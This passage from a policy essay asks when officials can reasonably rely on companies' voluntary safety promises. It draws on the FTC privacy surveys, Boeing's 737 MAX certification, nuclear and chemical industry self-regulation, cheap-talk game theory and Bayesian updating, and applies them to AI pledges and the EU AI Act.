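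Both commissioners in the minority wrote separate opinions. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed". Swindle complained that the report never weighed a law's costs against its benefits, although small companies were already dropping services for children because of the 1998 act. He also thought the headline figure of 20% hid rapid progress. The commission had compared it with 10% the year before, but the earlier survey had used easier criteria. On the closest comparison he could make, the share had risen from 10% to 25% in the random sample and from 22% to 57% among the popular sites.

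Leary, in *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, agreed that some legislation was appropriate but thought that clear notice alone would usually be enough.

Swindle was right about the trend, and a regulator deciding whether to wait another year should have given it more weight. Even on his figures, though, three-quarters of the random sample fell short after years of encouragement. His other main criticism was that the survey measured what sites said about security and access, not what they provided. It may therefore have missed good security at sites that didn't mention it, but also poor security at sites that advertised it. The AI scorecards based on companies' own publications have the same weakness.

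The FTC did not call its earlier patience a mistake. It had said in 1998 what would change its mind, and two years later it had the figures to decide. It asked for a law, but Congress passed no general online privacy statute in response, and in 2001 a new FTC chairman dropped the request in favour of enforcing existing law.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer. Boeing employees did many of the safety assessments for the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf, including work on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, and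 faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA after the crashes, acknowledged to a Senate committee in June 2020 that the agency had made mistakes in its oversight and that Boeing had made mistakes in its design. That September, the House transportation committee blamed "grossly inadequate" oversight by the FAA and Boeing's concealment of information. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one tried. None of the financial regulators had described this kind of deception.

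Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but tightened it. The law required companies to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who worked on its behalf. But after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker told senators that the agency's approach to Boeing had been too hands-off and relied too much on auditing paperwork.

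### How far each admission went

| Official or agency | Kind of statement | Who had made the decisions? | What the speaker did not concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan, 2008 | Partial admission | Largely Greenspan himself | That most derivatives needed regulation |
| Cox, 2008 | Full admission about one programme | His predecessors | That SEC staff were mainly to blame |
| Turner, 2009 | Full admission about the FSA's philosophy | His predecessors | That the FSA alone had made this error |
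| Sants, 2009 | Full admission about relying on managers | Partly Sants himself | That regulators bore the ultimate responsibility |
| FTC, 2000 | Change of policy without an admission | The same agency | That it had been wrong to wait |
| Dickson and Whitaker, 2020 and 2024 | Admissions of weak oversight | Largely their predecessors | That delegation should end |

The harshest criticism came from outsiders, so it should not be quoted as an admission by the regulators. This applies to the Treasury Committee's statement that "by any measure" the FSA had "failed dreadfully", and to the reports by the inspector general on Bear Stearns and by the House committee on Boeing.

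Officials spoke most freely about other people's decisions. Greenspan, who had the most to answer for personally, qualified almost every concession. So an official's failure to admit misplaced trust is weak evidence that there was none, and a successor's admission may partly be a way to criticise the previous management.

Some officials who deal with AI have made related remarks. Senators Durbin and Hawley expressed regret about social media rather than AI. Senator Blumenthal came to distrust large technology companies but had no decision of his own to regret. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, sounded rather like Sants when he said that the government could not rely solely on AI companies, but he did not say that it had done so before.

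### When self-regulation has worked

These cases are a biased sample, because regulators have no reason to apologise when their trust in firms turns out well. Two industries that set up their own safety programmes after disasters are a better comparison.

American chemical companies adopted a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to sign codes of good practice. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, some owned by members and some not, and compared each one's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

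Members tended to be dirtier than other firms before the programme started, and they improved more slowly afterwards. This is strong evidence against the idea that the pledge drove improvement, though it does not prove that joining made a company worse, because the firms that joined may have differed in ways that the data missed. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. In those years the programme had no compulsory outside checks, so a company could share in the good reputation without doing the work.

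King and Lenox could find this only because a federal law made both members and non-members report their toxic emissions. Without that law, they would have had to rely on what companies chose to publish, as researchers who score AI companies mostly do.

Nuclear power is the favourable case. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other companies, to inspect and rate each plant. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a company's insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns and other signs of trouble fell sharply during the 1980s.

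In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, Joseph Rees (1994) explains why nuclear companies took the institute seriously. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, so each company had a stake in the others' safety. The companies also had to fear the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For years the institute criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, with little effect. Then in 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute pressed the owner again, and this time its top executives left. The commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say precisely how much of the industry's improvement came from peer review.

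### How well the comparison with AI holds

Greenspan and the FSA deferred to banks because they thought banks understood the risks better than officials did. This was often true, but a firm that understands a risk may still choose to take it. AI regulators face the same imbalance of knowledge.

The political pressure is similar too. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee that if the FSA had challenged banks before 2007, they would have pointed to their profits and their better-qualified experts, then asked for proof that their risks would end badly, which the FSA could not have given. A government that wanted to stop the release of an AI model today could face the same demand. Turner said that politicians of both main parties had pressed the FSA to do less, but the Treasury Committee answered that an independent regulator did not need their permission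 to do its job.

Cox's programme most closely resembles current arrangements. Investment banks could leave it at will, just as an AI company can end AISI's early access to its models. That threat weakens a supervisor even if no company leaves, because staff may hesitate to make demands that would drive one away.

The AI cases differ in other respects. The Fed, the FSA and the FAA had legal powers they chose not to use fully, so they could change course quickly once they lost confidence in firms. Most governments would first have to create such powers over frontier developers. Aircraft engineers also had decades of agreed methods for testing a flight control system, whereas nobody can yet test reliably for every dangerous ability in a model. Compulsory AI rules could therefore fail as the banks' capital standards did, with every company complying but the rules measuring the wrong thing.

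Before 2007, most bankers said the financial system had become safer. Several AI executives, by contrast, have warned that their own technology could be catastrophic, so officials who overlook the danger cannot as easily blame the industry for reassuring them.

The nuclear example fits AI least well on competition. American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by sharing safety lessons. AI companies compete for the same customers, and what one learns about controlling a model may help a rival build a better one. Like the nuclear operators, they fear that one company's accident could bring restrictions on all of them. Elon Musk described the accord's signatories as grading each other's homework. Nuclear operators did roughly the same, but a regulator could shut their plants.

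## When is it reasonable for an official to rely on a company's word?

The regulators who admitted trusting firms too much had the benefit of hindsight. Officials don't have it when they make a decision, so a fair test is whether a promise was good enough given what the official knew or could have found out at the time. By that test, the White House could reasonably accept company pledges as a stopgap in July 2023. Pledges were a poor substitute for a law by September 2024, and a worse one by September 2026. Most of these decisions probably had other causes, so this section considers whether the promises would have been a good enough reason for them.

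### What a costless promise can tell an official

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such a message can convey. An informed sender advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The receiver knows that the sender may distort the truth and allows for it. The paper proves that the sender will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver generally does better when the two sides want similar things.

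Suppose a company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, but the official thinks every value is equally likely. The official wants to match the company's freedom to the model's safety, so that a model at 0.6 gets 0.6, while the company always wants 0.1 more. If the company reported exact figures, it would add 0.1, the official would learn to subtract it, and the company would then add more, so the figures would be useless.

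Two crude messages can still be credible. The company says "fairly safe" if the true value is above 0.3 and "not very safe" if it is below. The official then allows an amount of freedom equal to the average value for that group, which is 0.65 or 0.15. A company whose model is at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits that the model is not very safe. But if the company wanted 0.25 more freedom than the official thought right, even these two messages would not be credible, and the official should ignore anything the company said.

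Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives two tests for a promise about future conduct. The promise is "self-signalling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it. If a friend wants company at dinner and says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests.

The promise "We will test every model thoroughly before release" fails the first test, because a company that planned to skimp on safety checks would also want officials to believe it. The promise probably fails the second too, since an official who believes it has less reason to check whether the company kept it. A promise to label AI-generated images in a common format does better, because each company gains from using the format once it expects the others to. That may be one reason watermarking was the best-kept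 of the 2023 White House commitments.

Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can have value. They observe that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, and that misleading a listener can hurt the speaker when their interests overlap. AI companies and governments share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but they disagree more about how much delay and expense a small risk justifies.

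The theory also suggests that an executive's warning usually deserves more weight than a reassurance, because a company has less to gain from saying its product is dangerous. The difference is smaller if the warning also advertises how powerful the product is, or encourages rules that would burden smaller rivals.

A company can make its word more credible by putting something at stake. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, describes a credible pledge as one whose maker will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if they back down. CSET was writing about governments, but the reasoning also applies to a company that gives outside testers the right to publish whatever they find.

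Evidence is more reliable than a company's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In those models, the listener can learn from silence. If a company could easily prove that its tests went well but does not, an official should suspect that they went badly, though secrecy sometimes has an innocent explanation.

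### How much should a pledge change an official's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how little an official may learn from a company's safety pledge. In an invented example, an official thinks a firm is 70% likely to be reliable. Reliable firms sign the pledge 95% of the time and unreliable firms 90%, because signing requires nothing of them and refusing looks bad. If the firm signs, the official's estimate should rise only to about 71%.

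When the firm signs, the official multiplies the starting probability of each type of firm by the chance that such a firm would sign. That gives 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 for a reliable firm and 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 for an unreliable one. Dividing 0.665 by the total of 0.935 gives about 0.71, so the signature raises the official's confidence that the firm is reliable from 70% to about 71%.

If reliable firms break such a pledge 10% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time, learning of a breach should lower the official's belief that the firm is reliable from 71% to about 33%. The table shows other cases.

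| What the official learns | Belief that the firm is reliable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% |
| The firm signs the pledge | 71% |
| It signs, and a full check shows that it kept the pledge | 82% |
| It signs, and nobody notices a breach, but only one breach in five would come to light | 73% |
| It signs, then breaks the pledge | 33% |
| It signs a costlier pledge, which 80% of reliable firms would sign but only 20% of unreliable ones | 90% |

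An official who has heard of no breaches but has hardly looked for any should be only slightly more confident in the company than when it signed the pledge. Vague wording also weakens the evidence. If a pledge were so unclear that reliable firms appeared to break it 40% of the time, an apparent breach would lower the official's belief that the company is reliable only to 66%.

Whether a 71% chance that a firm is reliable justifies waiting depends on the stakes. Suppose a rule would prevent the harm that an unreliable firm would otherwise cause, but would be wasted on a reliable one. At 71%, waiting makes sense only if that harm is less than about two and a half times the cost of an unnecessary rule. After a breach, the harm would have to be less than about half that cost. This calculation assumes that the rule works. If it does, people who think AI could kill thousands will conclude that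 officials should almost never wait, but a badly designed rule could impose its full cost and prevent very little harm.

### Start with cooperation and keep the power to do more

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out a way for regulators to trust firms without letting them take advantage. They think most companies obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law, while some obey only when it is profitable. Because constant punishment antagonises the willing companies and persuasion alone lets the others cheat, they draw on work by John Scholz to recommend "tit-for-tat", in which the regulator cooperates until a firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

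In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite arranges the regulator's options in a pyramid. Most regulatory action takes place at the base, where the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, the regulator can send a warning letter, then impose a fine, prosecute, and eventually suspend or revoke the firm's licence. A second pyramid, for a whole industry, starts with self-regulation and moves towards compulsory rules if firms abuse the privilege.

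The middle steps matter because regulators rarely use a drastic penalty. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever do it, and the stations know that. A government whose only power was to ban a frontier model would have the same difficulty.

Braithwaite argues that self-regulation and persuasion are both less likely to work if the regulator loses its toughest penalties. When companies signed the July 2023 pledges, they knew that an executive order was coming and that senators were discussing licences. Before anyone signed the 2026 accord, President Trump had promised not to support "guardrails", which removed much of the threat of regulation.

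The evidence for this part of the theory is suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. One was the Reserve Bank, which could take over other banks. But Braithwaite acknowledged that he could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than the rest.

*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* calls it a widespread assumption that firms regulate themselves properly only when government might otherwise step in. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found qualified support for this in a study of American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. But they were also more likely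 to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

Perhaps firms that volunteer are more likely to mean it, while those that sign to avoid a penalty do the minimum. This evidence suggests that close inspection helps, but that threatening firms to get them to sign may backfire. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement. The sites they studied already had to obey a federal law, whereas frontier AI developers made their pledges with no comparable law and almost nobody inspecting their work. In that respect, the AI companies resembled the early members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

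Braithwaite thinks regulators must depend heavily on persuasion when a technology changes faster than they can update detailed rules, which favours a lighter approach to AI. This premise is a reason to keep technical detail out of a law, but it does not require a government to give up the power to inspect or punish.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Officials also have to decide when to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, governments can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as he put it in a book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology keeps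 changing, and its effects appear only as people adopt it widely and build it into the economy.

In 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak thought it was too early for an AI law. By December 2026, another minister, Jonathan Reynolds, feared losing AI models that British businesses had come to use.

The dilemma is a poor reason to wait, because waiting only moves a government from the first half to the second. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping options open, for example by not depending on a single technology. Genus and Stirling add that officials who know little about a new technology may still know a good deal about similar past decisions. In 2023 ministers could not predict what AI agents would do three years later, but they could read about what had happened when regulators trusted banks to manage their own risks.

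A duty to report safety tests fits this advice well, because it informs officials and is easy to repeal later. Detailed technical standards are riskier early on, because changing them becomes expensive once companies have built their procedures around them.

### Six questions about an assurance

Together, these works suggest six questions for an official who is thinking of relying on a company's promise:

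1. Does it name an action and, where possible, a date, so that people can agree on whether the company did it?
2. Can someone outside the company check?
3. Would the company lose something it values by breaking its word?
4. Has it kept similar promises before?
5. Could the official change course quickly if the promise failed?
6. Is there no better source of information, such as an inspection, that the official could realistically use?

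A promise does not need to pass all six. Outside checking matters most, because without it a company can hide a breach, escape the consequences and keep a clean record. An official's ability to change course can make up for other weaknesses. Relying on a doubtful promise for three months while drafting a rule is much less risky than relying on it indefinitely.

The table applies the questions to what officials could have known on each date. The UK date is February 2024, when ministers cited confidence in voluntary measures as a reason to wait.

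| | White House, July 2023 | UK, February 2024 | California, September 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Some pledges | Partly: access to models, without detailed terms | Some pledges | Partly: four layers of control, but no definition of an independent auditor |
| Checkable | Public reports yes, security no | Yes: AISI knew which models it had received | Public reports yes, security no | Partly: auditors report to the company's board |
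| Costly to break | Mainly embarrassment | Mainly embarrassment | Mainly embarrassment | Embarrassment and the president's anger |
| Good record | Too early to say | Too early to say | Mixed, with specific complaints about OpenAI | Mixed, with recent break-ins |
| Easy to change course | Yes: an order was in preparation | Fairly: ministers had a majority | Less so: a new bill would take about a year | Yes in law, but Trump had ruled out restrictions |
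| No better source | Largely true | Partly true: AISI was new | False: the bill required audits | False: government could require tests or reports |
| Was reliance reasonable? | Yes, as a stopgap | Yes, for a short wait | No, as a substitute for the bill | No, except as a short trial |

The case for the White House accepting companies' pledges in 2023 rests almost entirely on what it did next. The worked example suggests that the pledges deserved little confidence, but the administration gave up very little by accepting them.

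Of the four, Britain had the promise that was easiest to check, because a testing body knows whether it has received a model. Its mistake was having no plan for a breach. The February document did not define what would count as losing confidence in voluntary measures, so ministers had no threshold to apply when companies reportedly withheld models that April. The US Federal Trade Commission's surveys of online privacy would have been a better example to follow.

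By the time SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, an official could have known about OpenAI's exit agreements, the early release of GPT-4 in India and reports that the company had given its Superalignment team too little computing power. These were allegations about one company, and some developers had behaved better. But the allegations were specific, and the bill would have required audits instead of relying on developers' word. The companies' pledges would have been a bad reason to veto it. Newsom gave other reasons, which a reader may still find good.

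The evidence against relying on promises was greatest at the time of the 2026 accord. That April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated accountability under the companies' voluntary commitments as "failing" because the companies reported on themselves and no outsider verified their reports. It added that companies could rewrite their commitments on their own, and that when one lowered its standards, its rivals had a commercial reason to follow. An outside auditor would address part of the first problem, but the accord does nothing about the other two. The arrangement could still prove a useful trial if the task force publishes the auditors' findings and recommends stronger rules where they find failures.

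### Could officials have done better?

Officials who waited to regulate can make a serious case that they did not know what good rules would look like, that a bad rule could have lasted for years, and that pledges were all they could get. The first claim has held up fairly well, given the problems with rules based on computing thresholds.

But officials had options between detailed standards and promises. Biden's order required companies to report their tests without telling them how to build a model, and SB 53 later made companies follow safety frameworks they had written themselves. Braithwaite called this kind of step "enforced self-regulation" and placed it just above self-regulation on his pyramid. A legislature could have taken it in 2023 with the limited understanding of the technology it had.

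Some officials could have obtained more than a company's word. Newsom only had to sign the bill. British ministers had the votes, though they could fairly worry that a company ordered to hand over a model might withdraw from the country instead. The White House had largely no alternative on matters such as watermarking, where it lacked the authority to make rules, and a senator without the votes had none in practice.

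Critics argue instead that officials had plenty of warnings and did not check. The warnings that Gary Marcus and Woodrow Hartzog gave senators in 2023 justified caution and a plan to verify, but they were mostly general and did not show that any particular company would break its word. An official who acted on every general warning would regulate almost everything. The complaints of 2024 were more specific, naming companies, promises and dates.

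The criticism about checking is harder to answer. Governments left researchers, journalists and campaigners to find out whether companies had kept their pledges, although governments could have done much of that work without legal powers. Tit-for-tat depends on noticing when the other side cheats, so a government that doesn't check has in effect chosen to cooperate whatever the company does.

In Britain, AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for access, and this may have discouraged ministers from scrutinising the companies. If so, the access that was supposed to let the government check the companies also made it less willing to criticise them.

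### The European Union legislated anyway

European officials heard much the same assurances and still passed a law. In May 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, agreed with Sundar Pichai of Google to work on a voluntary pact for AI companies, intended to cover the period before the AI Act took effect. OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels for lighter duties. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed holding makers of general-purpose models only to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December.

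The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, but the Act still applied to Meta, whereas a company that refused to sign the White House pledges had no comparable legal duties.

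Economic interests, rather than trust, may explain why Europe acted differently from the others. The EU had few frontier developers, so it could regulate an industry based mainly in America with less harm to its own companies. France and Germany had more to lose from strict rules than most member states because they had promising developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. California had many frontier developers, so strict rules there would have put more of its own companies at risk.

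Europe's experience also lends some support to the British and American officials who argued for waiting partly because detailed rules would be hard to write. The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them while the technology was changing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

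But legislators corrected the draft before it became law, and the proposed postponement left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. The law's slowness was a greater weakness for frontier safety. The Commission could not fine developers of those models until August 2026, three years after the first White House pledges and a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. European officials therefore also had to depend on companies' cooperation for most of that time, but they had a date when that dependence would end.
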